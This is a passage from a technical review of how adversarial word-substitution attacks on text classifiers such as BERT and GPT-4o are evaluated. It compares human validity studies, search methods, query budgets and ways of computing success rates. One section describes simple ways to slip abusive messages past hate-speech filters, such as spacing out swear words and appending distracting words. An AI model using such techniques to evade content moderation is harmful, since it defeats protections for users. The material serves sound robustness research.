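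The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that it therefore overestimates the share of valid attacks, because several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable text. But some texts are probably easier to paraphrase than others, which would make the formula underestimate that share. If 24% of texts received only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, with the same number of changes in each, $q$ would still be 0.24, but 24% of the attacks would be valid. The finding that most replacements fail is better supported than the 96% to 99% estimate, which does not come directly from raters' judgments.

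### Checking replacements against a dictionary

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) investigates the cause of these bad replacements using WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its synonym is "commend". Another sense, to push for something, has the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". PWWS takes synonyms from every sense, so it may well turn the sentence into "I highly urge it".

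Researchers examined 4,140 AG News stories with which PWWS had fooled BERT. PWWS had replaced 26,600 words, or about six per story. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word as the story used it, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense.

Other sources of replacements contained even fewer synonyms. For each word that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee collected the 30 words with the nearest counter-fitted vectors. These lists held an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. Lists of 30 predictions from BERT averaged 0.08 right-sense synonyms when BERT couldn't see the original word and 0.14 when it could.

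No people rated these words, and the dictionary test makes mistakes. A program guessed the sense of each original word, and some wrong guesses probably counted against PWWS. WordNet may also omit words that a reader would accept. But in the study by Hauser and colleagues, raters accepted only 13% of PWWS's replacements in context, fewer than the 20.2% that pass the dictionary test. The test therefore doesn't seem too strict for PWWS, although the two studies used partly different texts. It may be too strict for TextFooler, because raters accepted TextFooler's replacements far more often than its candidate lists would suggest. That comparison is loose, however, because TextFooler's constraints filter those lists.

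Chiang and Lee also tested whether the usual constraints remove bad candidates. They scored how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The score was 0.980 for antonyms, 0.627 for wrong-sense synonyms, and 0.433, which is worse than chance, for other forms of the same word. "Recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is, so a higher word-similarity threshold favours changes of number and tense.

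Sentence similarity didn't help much in detecting changes in meaning either. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) scored texts with antonyms about as close to the original as texts with synonyms. Replacing up to ten words with random common words still left similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher.

These results show a weakness of the tightened TextFooler, which often just changes a word's ending when the word threshold is 0.9. In one successful attack, it changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. LanguageTool should catch the ungrammatical changes, but Chiang and Lee found that it misses many errors. They took 1,039 news texts in which it had detected no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form. LanguageTool then detected an average of 0.97 errors per text. The zeros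 for grammar in the earlier table therefore mean only that LanguageTool found no added errors.

### Asking readers for the label

A classifier is wrong about an altered text only if its answer differs from that text's correct label, so a more direct test is to ask readers to classify the altered text. Dyrmishi and colleagues did this with 378 participants and over 3,000 texts. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers built from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time and in mixed order, and never both versions of the same review. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. In a later part, they compared altered texts with their originals.

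In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of altered reviews and 88.8% of originals. The researchers describe this as 28% of altered texts changing class for human readers. But participants also mislabelled about 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the error.

The attacks differed widely. The table sets the results beside those of Hauser and colleagues for the four attacks that both studies cover.

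| Attack | Replacements that pass in context | Meaning kept, 1–4 | Correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 2.47 | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 2.09 | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 2.07 | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 1.70 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Unaltered reviews | – | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

The attacks rank in the same order in each of the first three columns of figures, although the two studies used different raters and questions, and mostly different texts. The ranking therefore seems much more reliable than any single percentage. Among the other five attacks, readers' accuracy stayed above 84% for a faster version of the genetic attack and two others. It was 63.5% for PSO, which uses another evolutionary search, and 55.4% for CLARE, which takes its replacements from a language model.

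BAE's texts were the least suspicious of the four in the table, but readers labeled only 55.4% of them correctly, barely better than guessing. That figure could mean that about 43% of the reviews were damaged so that they clearly expressed the opposite opinion, or that about 86% were damaged so that readers had to guess. A "can't tell" option would have distinguished the two cases.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's reviews and 21.4% of originals, close to the 57% and 18.6% that Morris and colleagues had earlier found with crowdworkers. The sample included an unusually even spread of lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of words changed. Suspicion rose with the number of changes, so typical outputs might attract somewhat less suspicion. Label accuracy didn't depend on the number of changes.

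Dyrmishi and colleagues report stranger results for grammar. People found more grammar errors in texts they thought were written by humans, and fewer in heavily altered texts. CLARE apparently produced the most errors when readers saw only its texts but added the fewest when they also saw the originals, and BERT-Attack did the reverse. Backwards coding would explain all of this. Participants were asked whether a text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If Dyrmishi and colleagues counted "yes" as reporting an error, readers were in fact more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect. Their conclusion that perceived grammar doesn't explain suspicion should wait until someone checks the raw answers, which they have released.

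### Why the rates differ so much

Depending on the study, TextFooler either almost never produces a valid text or nearly always does.

| Study | What raters saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Both full texts, changes highlighted | Whether meaning is preserved, pass mark 4 of 5 | Average of 3.28 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Two 11-word fragments, one change highlighted | Whether meaning is preserved, pass mark 5 of 7 | 24% of replacements pass, about 4% of attacks estimated valid |
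| Dyrmishi and colleagues | The altered text alone | Positive or negative | 85.9% labelled correctly, against 88.8% of originals |

The results of a human check depend most on the question readers are asked. Readers who are asked only whether a review is favourable can answer correctly even if half its details are wrong, so they can miss changes in meaning that they would notice if they compared the review with the original.

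The amount of text shown also matters. When Hauser and colleagues showed workers bare word pairs, 21% of PWWS's replacements passed, but only 13% did in context, because many of its synonyms have the wrong sense for the sentence. TextFooler's rate hardly changed. Hauser and colleagues also suspect that workers who compare two long documents don't look closely and so agree too easily that the meaning is the same. Highlighting the changes may prevent this. Morris and colleagues highlighted them, and TextFooler's average rating was almost the same for long IMDB reviews (3.41) as for single-sentence MR reviews (3.37).

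Raising the pass mark can halve an attack's rate. If Hauser and colleagues had required an average of 6 instead of 5, TextFooler's rate would have fallen from 24% to 12% and PWWS's from 13% to 6%. Requiring every replacement in a text to reach 5, instead of only the average, lowers TextFooler's rate to about 4%.

These choices directly affect the attack success rate. In tests by Hauser and colleagues, TextFooler fooled BERT on 90.5% of Yelp reviews. Counting only the estimated 4% of attacks that are valid would lower that rate to roughly 3.6%. If readers label TextFooler's texts nearly as accurately as the originals, a label test would still count most of the attacks in the 90.5% as successes.

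### When the meaning changes but the label doesn't

An attack on a classifier is valid as long as the correct label stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), an early survey, required that the alteration leave the "should-be" output unchanged, and noted that few studies had considered this. If an attack garbles a football report but leaves it recognizably about football, the right topic is still sport, and a classifier that labels it "business" is wrong. By this standard, the estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid is much too high, particularly for AG News, where the labels are broad topics.

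TextFooler keeps the meaning of some texts but arguably not of others. It changed "payne has created a beautiful canvas" to "payne has fabricated a sumptuous canvas", which is odd but still praise. It also changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", which arguably removes the criticism, so the victim model's switch to positive may be correct.

The label results support the claim by Jin and colleagues that people still classify TextFooler's texts correctly, at least for short reviews, but they don't support the claim that the texts keep their meaning. With BAE, PWWS and BERT-Attack, people often no longer give the attacked text its original label. The defence that only the label matters therefore works only for some attacks, and an attack paper can't rely on it without having people label the attacked texts.

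Label preservation is also a weak requirement for some uses. An attacker could falsify most of the positive statements in a long review without changing its overall sentiment. If a classifier then errs, the test still shows a fault in the model, but not that the model treats synonyms inconsistently. That claim requires the stricter test of meaning.

### Whether attackers need to be subtle

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question the demand for small and natural changes in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They argue that researchers use adversarial texts for several purposes and wrongly apply the same rules to all of them. High-quality texts matter for training a model on altered examples. But a person trying to get an abusive message past a filter wants the message to still convey the abuse, and doesn't care whether readers notice the tampering.

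In a vulgar joke about a toaster, the PWWS attack replaced "toaster" with "wassailer", which ruined the joke. A realistic attacker would instead put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end. Every reader would notice these changes but still understand the message.

Chen and colleagues prioritize fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries. Small changes and good grammar come second. Their attack, ROCKET, uses simple tricks such as inserting spaces, swapping letters and adding distracting words, and it needs only the detector's labels. On HSOL, a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded on 72.4% of texts with an average of 18.5 queries, while TextFooler succeeded on 10.4% with 78.5. DeepWordBug, an existing misspelling attack, succeeded on 85.4% in its stronger setting. But none of the tested methods succeeded on more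 than 2.2% of the emails in SpamAssassin, a spam dataset.

Chen and colleagues drop the requirement that changes be hard to notice, but they still require the text to convey the attacker's message. An attack that leaves readers unsure whether a review is positive fails by their standard too. They also accept that spam and fake news work better if they read naturally.

Dyrmishi and colleagues put more weight on cases where the text must also deceive a human reader. A phishing email with awkward wording may pass a filter but fail to deceive its recipient. They also excluded misspelling attacks from their study because readers notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. However, Chen and colleagues report that a leading defence couldn't handle ROCKET, so software may not easily detect attacks that people do. The right constraints depend on who has to read the text. A suspicion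 test is central for phishing or fake reviews but adds little for abuse aimed at a willing or captive audience.

### Predicting what readers will suspect

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, consider cases where an attack must not make readers suspicious, and argue that a yes-or-no judgement of suspiciousness is too crude. In one review, a misspelling attack changed "graced" to "gaced" in the phrase "graced with the kind of social texture", which a reader might take for a typing error. TextFooler changed the same phrase to "complied with the kind of social textures", and "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies". Both versions are altered, but most people would find TextFooler's much stranger.

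People can suspect unaltered texts too. Tonni and colleagues re-examined the votes that Morris and colleagues had collected and found a review that five of ten workers labeled "computer-altered" both before and after the attack. A suspicion score for an altered text therefore means little without the score for its original.

Tonni and colleagues collected graded ratings of how suspicious texts from four attacks looked, including TextFooler, BAE and the genetic attack, and trained a model to predict the ratings. In a small experiment, they built the predictor into an attack and obtained texts that looked less suspicious. An attack could use such a predictor to estimate readers' suspicion during its search, when human ratings aren't available. But the predictor estimates only suspicion, and BAE's results show that a text can look unsuspicious even when it no longer fits its original label.

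An attack that searches for texts an automatic judge accepts can find ones the judge accepts wrongly, even if the judge is a large language model asked whether two texts mean the same. Chiang and Lee recommend testing such judges on the abnormal sentences that attacks produce, because good performance on ordinary text may not carry over. For example, some of the tightened TextFooler's successful attacks fooled the grammar checker LanguageTool as well as BERT.

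## Choosing the search method and query budget

Even with every constraint fixed, an attack's success rate still depends on its search method and its query budget.

### What each search method costs

Suppose a review has 200 words and each word has 50 permitted replacements. An attack that uses the classifier's confidence scores needs one query for each altered text it scores.

Full greedy search tries every replacement at every position, makes the one change that lowers the correct label's score most, and repeats this on the changed text. With 200 positions and 50 replacements for each, the first change takes 10,000 queries. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best altered texts after each round. If it keeps eight, the second round takes nearly 80,000 queries. However, it can find combinations that full greedy search misses because their first replacement didn't lower the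 score most.

TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE use greedy search with word importance ranking, which needs far fewer queries. It ranks the words once and then works through one position at a time, using up to 50 queries per position.

Genetic search and particle swarm search alter many copies of the text in parallel. In each round, genetic search tries replacements for only one random word per copy. With 60 copies and 50 possible replacements per word, a round takes about 3,000 queries, however long the text is. Particle swarm search tries replacements at every position in every copy, so a round on a 200-word text could take 60 × 200 × 50 = 600,000 queries. It also mixes each copy with that copy's best version so far and the best version found across all copies.

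Yoo and colleagues give a formula for how each search method's query count grows. In the table, $W$ is the number of words, $T$ the number of replacements per word, $b$ the number of texts that beam search keeps, $p$ the number of copies and $g$ the number of rounds. The last column shows the average query counts they measured for successful attacks on BERT, using Yelp reviews and replacements from HowNet.

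| Search method | Queries grow as | 200 words, 50 replacements | Measured on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with ranking by deletion | $WT$ | 10,000 | 364 |
| Full greedy | $W^2T$ | 2 million | 3,668 |
| Beam, $b=8$ | $bW^2T$ | 16 million | 19,810 |
| Genetic, $p=60$, $g=20$ | $gpT$ | 60,000 | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm, $p=60$, $g=20$ | $gpWT$ | 12 million | 62,346 |

The third column is a rough worst case, in which the attack never succeeds. Real attacks usually stop much earlier. The formulas matter most for long texts, since doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the number of queries for a ranked search but roughly quadruples it for full greedy or beam search.

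### Which word to change first

Ranked searches differ in how they order the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, while other attacks mask it by replacing it with a token for an unknown word. Both methods require one query per word.

PWWS multiplies the effect of masking a word by the effect of its best replacement. It has to try every replacement to find the best one, which adds 10,000 queries in the 200-word example. An attacker with access to the model's inner workings can rank words without deleting any, using the size of the gradient to measure how strongly the output depends on each word. Ordering words randomly requires no queries and serves as a baseline.

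With a budget of 500 queries, ranking the 200-word review by deletion takes 201, including one for the original text. That leaves 299, enough to try all 50 replacements at five positions. An attack that takes the words in random order needs only the one query for the original, so it can cover nine positions. Ranking is worthwhile here only if its five positions do more damage than nine random ones. On a 20-word review, ranking takes 21 queries and leaves enough for nine positions, the same number as random order.

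Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, object to deletion for a different reason. Removing a word also changes the text's meaning, so it's unclear whether the score fell because the word mattered or because the text no longer made sense. Their attack instead estimates each word's importance with a separate model trained on a different dataset. It then groups similar replacements and queries the victim model with one from each group. They report that the attack uses 75% fewer queries on average than earlier attacks and lowers the success rate by less than 2%.

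How many queries this attack saves depends on what it is compared with. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) measured 557 queries for it on IMDB, against 1,672 for PWWS. When replacements came from counter-fitted vectors, however, it needed 770 queries, against 712 for TextFooler, although those two runs may not have used exactly the same settings.

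Attacks can also save queries by removing larger pieces of text. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) describes an attack that removes the first half of a text, then the second, and repeats this on whichever half mattered more. This finds an influential word among 200 in about 16 queries. The paper reports up to 60% fewer queries, with some drop in attack success.

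Finding the first word with fewer queries doesn't always reduce the attack's total, since an attack that changes many words must search again for each one. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, found that BinarySelect used an average of 484 queries on IMDB reviews against DistilBERT, while ordinary ranking used 425. Their own method, which finds the most influential sentence and then ranks the words within it, used 362 queries and succeeded on 98% of texts, compared with 99% for ordinary ranking. They illustrate the improvement with the 25% drop from 484 to 362, but the reduction from ordinary ranking is only 15%. Against Llama 3, the sentence method used between 436 and 459 queries, slightly more than ordinary ranking's 430.

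### Comparing search methods in the same search space

Yoo and colleagues ran all these search methods under the same constraints. They attacked BERT and an LSTM with 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 MR reviews, and BERT alone with 1,000 SNLI sentence pairs. They built three search spaces, one each with replacement words from counter-fitted vectors, HowNet and WordNet. Every space required matching parts of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9, measured by BERTScore for the counter-fitted and HowNet spaces and by the Universal Sentence Encoder for the WordNet space. The counter-fitted space also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the original word and its replacement. No attack could change a word twice, and none had a query limit.

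The original versions of the two population methods could combine two permitted texts into one that broke the constraints, so Yoo and colleagues added a check on the combined texts.

The table shows success rates against BERT, in percent. CF stands for counter-fitted vectors, HN for HowNet and WN for WordNet.

| Search method | Yelp CF | Yelp HN | Yelp WN | MR CF | MR HN | MR WN | SNLI CF | SNLI HN | SNLI WN |
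|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, deletion | 33.7 | 91.9 | 54.3 | 17.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 18.5 | 84.8 | 46.7 |
| Ranked, masking | 33.2 | 92.3 | 55.3 | 17.8 | 53.6 | 55.6 | 19.3 | 85.1 | 47.3 |
| Ranked, PWWS | 35.3 | 95.1 | 58.2 | 21.0 | 73.6 | 58.2 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 49.1 |
| Ranked, gradient | 33.2 | 77.6 | 53.7 | 19.8 | 56.6 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 68.4 | 46.9 |
| Random order | 29.9 | 72.3 | 53.9 | 17.6 | 48.8 | 53.4 | 18.3 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
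| Full greedy | 39.5 | 93.2 | 63.2 | 20.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 19.8 | 87.3 | 49.6 |
| Beam, 8 texts | 42.7 | 95.6 | 67.3 | 21.8 | 81.2 | 65.8 | 20.1 | 89.4 | 52.6 |
| Genetic | 37.6 | 89.3 | 62.1 | 21.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 20.0 | 89.0 | 52.2 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 96.6 | 74.9 | 21.8 | 82.4 | 65.4 | 20.1 | 89.1 | 51.9 |

The corresponding average numbers of queries, for successful attacks only, vary far more.

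| Search method | Yelp CF | Yelp HN | Yelp WN | MR CF | MR HN | MR WN | SNLI CF | SNLI HN | SNLI WN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, deletion | 189 | 364 | 238 | 29 | 59 | 40 | 22 | 47 | 30 |
| Ranked, masking | 187 | 344 | 232 | 28 | 58 | 40 | 22 | 47 | 30 |
| Ranked, PWWS | 259 | 1,300 | 395 | 41 | 205 | 71 | 26 | 116 | 42 |
| Ranked, gradient | 55 | 189 | 94 | 14 | 46 | 24 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
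| Random order | 61 | 279 | 118 | 12 | 49 | 24 | 5 | 30 | 11 |
| Full greedy | 810 | 3,668 | 1,480 | 35 | 214 | 69 | 7 | 77 | 19 |
| Beam, 8 texts | 5,546 | 19,810 | 9,674 | 175 | 632 | 303 | 18 | 125 | 49 |
| Genetic | 5,098 | 11,015 | 8,257 | 516 | 1,670 | 1,063 | 78 | 477 | 250 |
| Particle swarm | 20,279 | 62,346 | 28,971 | 2,413 | 2,039 | 2,078 | 1,248 | 398 | 975 |

Beam search and particle swarm search had the highest success rates. Across both models, particle swarm search was on average only 1.2% more successful than beam search with a beam width of eight, and it used 6.3 times as many queries even excluding one extreme case. Genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, but had a higher success rate in only one. The PWWS ranking usually beat deletion and masking, but it needed more queries than full greedy search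 in eight combinations and was usually less successful.

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked search for texts longer than a few sentences. Beam search also changed the fewest words. With replacements drawn from counter-fitted word embeddings, and counting only the Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 6.9% when words were ranked by deletion and 8.2% when they were attacked in random order.

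### How much the search space contributes

Yoo and colleagues criticize earlier papers for crediting a new search method with improvements that may have come from a looser search space. Their examples include TextFooler's comparison with the genetic attack and a 2019 attack based on random sampling. The 2019 attack was reported to beat the genetic attack, but it had no constraints to preserve meaning, and Yoo and colleagues couldn't replicate its results. They acknowledge that the PWWS paper and the paper that introduced particle swarm search used consistent search spaces, though each compared only a few methods.

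Their results show how large an effect changing the search space can have, though they don't calculate how much of the earlier gains came from it. On MR, particle swarm search with HowNet has a success rate of 82.4%, compared with 17.0% for TextFooler's deletion ranking with counter-fitted vectors, a gap of 65.4 points. The gap falls to 28.8 points if both methods use HowNet and to 4.8 if both use counter-fitted vectors.

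The search method therefore accounts for 44% or 7% of the original gap, depending on which search space both methods use. Neither figure is the single correct one, because a better search method helps more in a larger search space. A new search method needs testing in several search spaces, including the one its competitor was designed for.

### When random choices work nearly as well

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) question whether these benchmarks test search methods at all. They had adapted an optimization technique from image attacks that estimates a gradient by querying the model with nearby inputs. It hardly improved on the existing methods, so they tried much simpler attacks.

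These attacks take the words in random order and try one replacement for each. They choose it at random or pick the permitted word whose vector is closest to, or farthest from, the original word's. They keep the replacement if it lowers the correct label's score. A stronger version goes through the text repeatedly and, unlike the other methods, can change the same word more than once.

Berger and colleagues tested the attacks on BERT in the counter-fitted search space from the earlier benchmark, and again without its similarity and grammar constraints. The second test still required replacements to come from a word's 50 nearest neighbours. The table shows their results for MR.

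| Search method | Success, strict | Queries, strict | Success, loose | Queries, loose | Words changed, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100.0% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Ranked, deletion | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100.0% | 4,010 | 10.5% |
| Estimated gradient | 20.4% | 33 | 97.9% | 119 | 17.8% |
| One random word | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
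| Closest word | 11.1% | 5 | 55.5% | 13 | 30.0% |
| Farthest word | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
| Repeated random words | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |

With strict constraints, repeated random choices did slightly better than ranking by deletion and used half as many queries. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of replacements left to search. At a word cosine of 0.9, the average word in the counter-fitted vocabulary has only 0.72 permitted replacements, and the other constraints remove some of those.

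At that average, a 200-word text would have about 144 possible single-word changes, so trying them all would take fewer queries than ranking the words by deletion. The small number of possible changes also explains why full greedy search needed only 7 queries on SNLI in the counter-fitted space, while ranking by deletion needed 22.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the victim models are too easy to fool and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. The first claim is hard to dispute, since random choices succeeded on 98.7% of texts. But the random attacks changed 37.5% of the words, four times as many as full greedy search, so they often produced much worse texts. A search method can be valuable because it finds smaller changes, even if it doesn't succeed more often.

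The second part is less convincing. The strict thresholds came from human ratings, and loosening them to enlarge the search space would admit texts that readers reject. Search can also matter under constraints. In the HowNet results on MR, success rates ranged from 48.8% for random order to 82.4% for particle swarm search. Berger and colleagues tested only the two extremes, a search space with almost no choices and one where almost any choice works.

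A random baseline takes very little compute to run. If a new search method barely beats it, the method's reported success rate is mostly due to the search space and the victim model.

### What an average query count leaves out

Many papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which can make a weaker attack look more efficient. Suppose two attacks are each run on 100 texts with a budget of 500 queries per text, and failed attempts use the whole budget. Both succeed on the same 50 easy texts, with 50 queries each. Attack A fails on all the others, while attack B also succeeds on 30 harder texts, with 400 queries each. Attack A averages 50 queries per successful attack and attack B about 181, but over all 100 texts attack B averages fewer queries (245, compared with 275 for attack A).

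| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Average queries, successes only | 50 | 181 |
| Average queries, all texts | 275 | 245 |

B never needs more queries than A on any text, yet its average over successes is more than three times as high. Those 30 harder texts raise B's average but are left out of A's, because A failed on them.

Belde and colleagues average query counts over successful attacks only, which can hide a lower success rate. On IMDB reviews against GPT-2, a combination of their two methods averaged 463 queries, 22% fewer than the 593 for ordinary ranking, but the success rate also fell from 90% to 69%.

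Lee and colleagues compare the average number of queries used by their attack, BBA, and by PWWS, both over all attacked texts and over only the texts on which both attacks succeeded. BBA fits a statistical model to the results of earlier queries to predict which altered texts are worth trying next. With the same permitted replacements, BBA fooled BERT on 363 of 500 AG News stories, and PWWS fooled it on 267. Over all attacked texts, PWWS averaged 367 queries and BBA 217, a ratio of about 1.7. On the 262 texts where both attacks succeeded, the averages were 311 and 154, a ratio of about 2.

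Averaging query counts only over texts where both attacks succeed is a fair comparison, but it omits every text where only one succeeds. Averaging over all texts includes those, but the result depends on when an unsuccessful attack stops. A ranked search stops when it has no words left to try, while a population search continues until its last round.

The query count also depends on what an attack does after it succeeds. Once BBA has fooled the model, it looks for a version of the text with fewer changed words. Without this step, it needed 124 queries instead of 217 on AG News and 25 instead of 94 on MR, with the same success rates.

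Some differences remain hard to explain. For genetic search on MR with strict constraints, Yoo and colleagues report 516 queries, while Berger and colleagues report 2,659. The two groups' figures for full greedy and beam search are almost identical, so different averaging methods probably don't fully account for the gap.

### Success at every budget

A curve of success against budget avoids most of these problems. Let $q_i$ be the number of queries an attack needs to fool the model on text $i$, and let $q_i$ be infinite if it never does. For $N$ attacked texts, the success rate within a budget of $B$ queries is

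$$S(B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[q_i\le B]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the attack succeeded in time and 0 if it didn't. In the example above, A and B have the same curve up to 399 queries, at 50%, and B rises to 80% at 400. The curve also contains the average over all texts. If failed attempts use the whole budget, that average is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{B-1}\bigl(1-S(k)\bigr)$$

which is the area above the curve. Two attacks can have the same average and still differ greatly at a particular budget, so the average can't replace the curve.

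Which attack is better can depend on the query budget. Yoo and colleagues found that on Yelp and MR, ranked searches fooled the classifier on many texts within relatively few queries, but full greedy and beam search eventually overtook them. At the smallest budgets, random order did better than ranking by deletion or masking, because those methods were still using their queries to rank words. On SNLI, the ranking queries didn't help at first, and other methods were more efficient.

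Other studies also found that the ranking of search methods changes with the query budget. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021), TextFooler did well at first but levelled off, and a search that could return to earlier versions of a text was ahead after a few hundred queries. *TextHacker* (2022) reports that genetic and particle swarm search did poorly against BERT on IMDB with up to 2,000 queries, then improved rapidly. A test capped at 2,000 queries would therefore rank particle swarm search near the bottom, although it had some of the highest success rates when Yoo and colleagues set no limit. *BufferSearch* (2023) gives results both without a limit and for a range of budgets.

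For many attacks, a researcher can draw the whole curve from a single run with a large budget by recording how many queries each success took. This doesn't work if the attack's behaviour depends on its budget. *PivotAttack* describes an attack that uses up to 80% of its budget to find the words that keep the prediction from changing, and adjusts its limit on changed words to the number of queries left. The first 100 queries of a 500-query run can therefore differ from a run with a budget of 100, so each point on the curve needs its own run.

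### Budgets in papers from 2025 and 2026

Attacks in recent papers use from one to several hundred queries per text. Belde and colleagues let their attacks change every word if necessary, and successful attacks typically took 300 to 600 queries on IMDB. Papers on label-only attacks more often set a fixed query limit.

*LBA* bases its query limits on the average number of queries TextFooler needs for each dataset. It also counts the queries that label-only attacks use to find their first altered text. The table shows success rates against BERT at each of *LBA*'s three budgets. The five label-only attacks share a success rate because they all begin with the same random replacements.

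| Dataset | Average words | Query budgets | TextFooler, which sees scores | Label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 50, 100, 150 | 13.7%, 51.9%, 73.2% | 90.7%, 93.6%, 94.6% |
| AG News | 43 | 100, 200, 300 | 16.1%, 36.2%, 55.9% | 78.0%, 86.0%, 87.7% |
| Yelp | 152 | 200, 400, 600 | 32.2%, 63.0%, 80.1% | 97.1%, 99.4%, 99.6% |
| IMDB | 215 | 400, 700, 1,000 | 40.3%, 66.0%, 75.0% | 87.3%, 88.8%, 93.3% |

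TextFooler's success rate on MR rises from 13.7% to 73.2% when only the query budget changes, from 50 to 150. A paper could make TextFooler look like a weak or a strong baseline just by choosing the budget.

The label-only attacks appear much stronger than TextFooler, despite receiving less information, because they begin with large random changes. At the smallest query budget on MR, the oldest label-only attack changed 31% of the words and LBA changed 14%. More queries mainly reduce these changes, which fell to 24% and 12% with 150 queries.

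For such attacks, a curve of success against budget is nearly flat and misses most of the benefit of the queries. A second curve, showing the share of words changed at each budget, is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the altered texts keep their original label. In a test with a budget of 100 queries, ten volunteers gave only 70.4% of LBA's altered MR reviews their original label, so LBA's 93.6% success rate in that setting includes many texts that readers would also classify differently.

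*PivotAttack* compares eight label-only attacks under a limit of 100 queries for every dataset, including Yelp, where the reviews it uses average 133 words. A search that ranked words by deleting them one at a time would run out of queries before it finished ranking a review of that length. The highest success rate against BERT on Yelp was 9.7%. The paper also shows curves from 50 to 500 queries for two datasets of short texts.

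Even an identical query budget doesn't make results comparable. *LBA* and *PivotAttack* both test LeapAttack, an older label-only method, against BERT on MR with 100 queries. LeapAttack succeeded on 93.6% of texts in *LBA* and 37.6% in *PivotAttack*. It changed 17.0% of the words in *LBA* and 5.0% in *PivotAttack*, so a tighter limit on changed words probably explains much of the gap. The two papers also used different BERT models and samples of reviews.

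An attack can also run most of its search on a different model. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has the victim model label 50 texts, then trains a substitute model on groups formed from those texts and labels. The attack ranks words and tests replacements on the substitute, and sends only the finished text to the victim model. Against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, it succeeded on an average of 45.5% of texts from Emotion, a dataset of Twitter messages, with one query per text. With five queries per text, it could try five versions and needed only one to work, and the success rate rose to 69.4%.

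These counts omit the 50 queries used to label the training texts. Those queries add only 0.05 queries per text when 1,000 texts are attacked, but they add one per text when 50 are attacked, which doubles the number of queries for the one-query attack.

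## Choosing the test texts and counting successes

An attack's success rate depends on which model and texts the researcher picks and which outcomes count as successes, even when the constraints, search method and query budget are fixed.

### Five numbers from one run

Let $N$ be the number of test texts, $C$ the number that the victim model classifies correctly before the attack, and $S$ the number of those that the attack flips to a wrong label. Then

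$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{S}{C},\qquad \text{accuracy under attack}=\frac{C-S}{N}$$

The model's accuracy before the attack, $C/N$, is its clean accuracy. If $a$ is the clean accuracy, $s$ the success rate and $u$ the accuracy under attack, each of the last two gives the other:

$$u=a(1-s),\qquad s=1-\frac{u}{a}$$

Suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 690 of those 920. The accuracy under attack is 230/1,000, or 23%. The attack's success rate could be any of four values, depending on how it is calculated.

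| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped texts, out of those first classified correctly | 690/920 | 75% |
| All wrong answers after the attack, out of all texts | 770/1,000 | 77% |
| Flipped texts, out of all texts | 690/1,000 | 69% |
| As in the first row, without 100 unflipped texts that hit the query budget | 690/820 | 84% |

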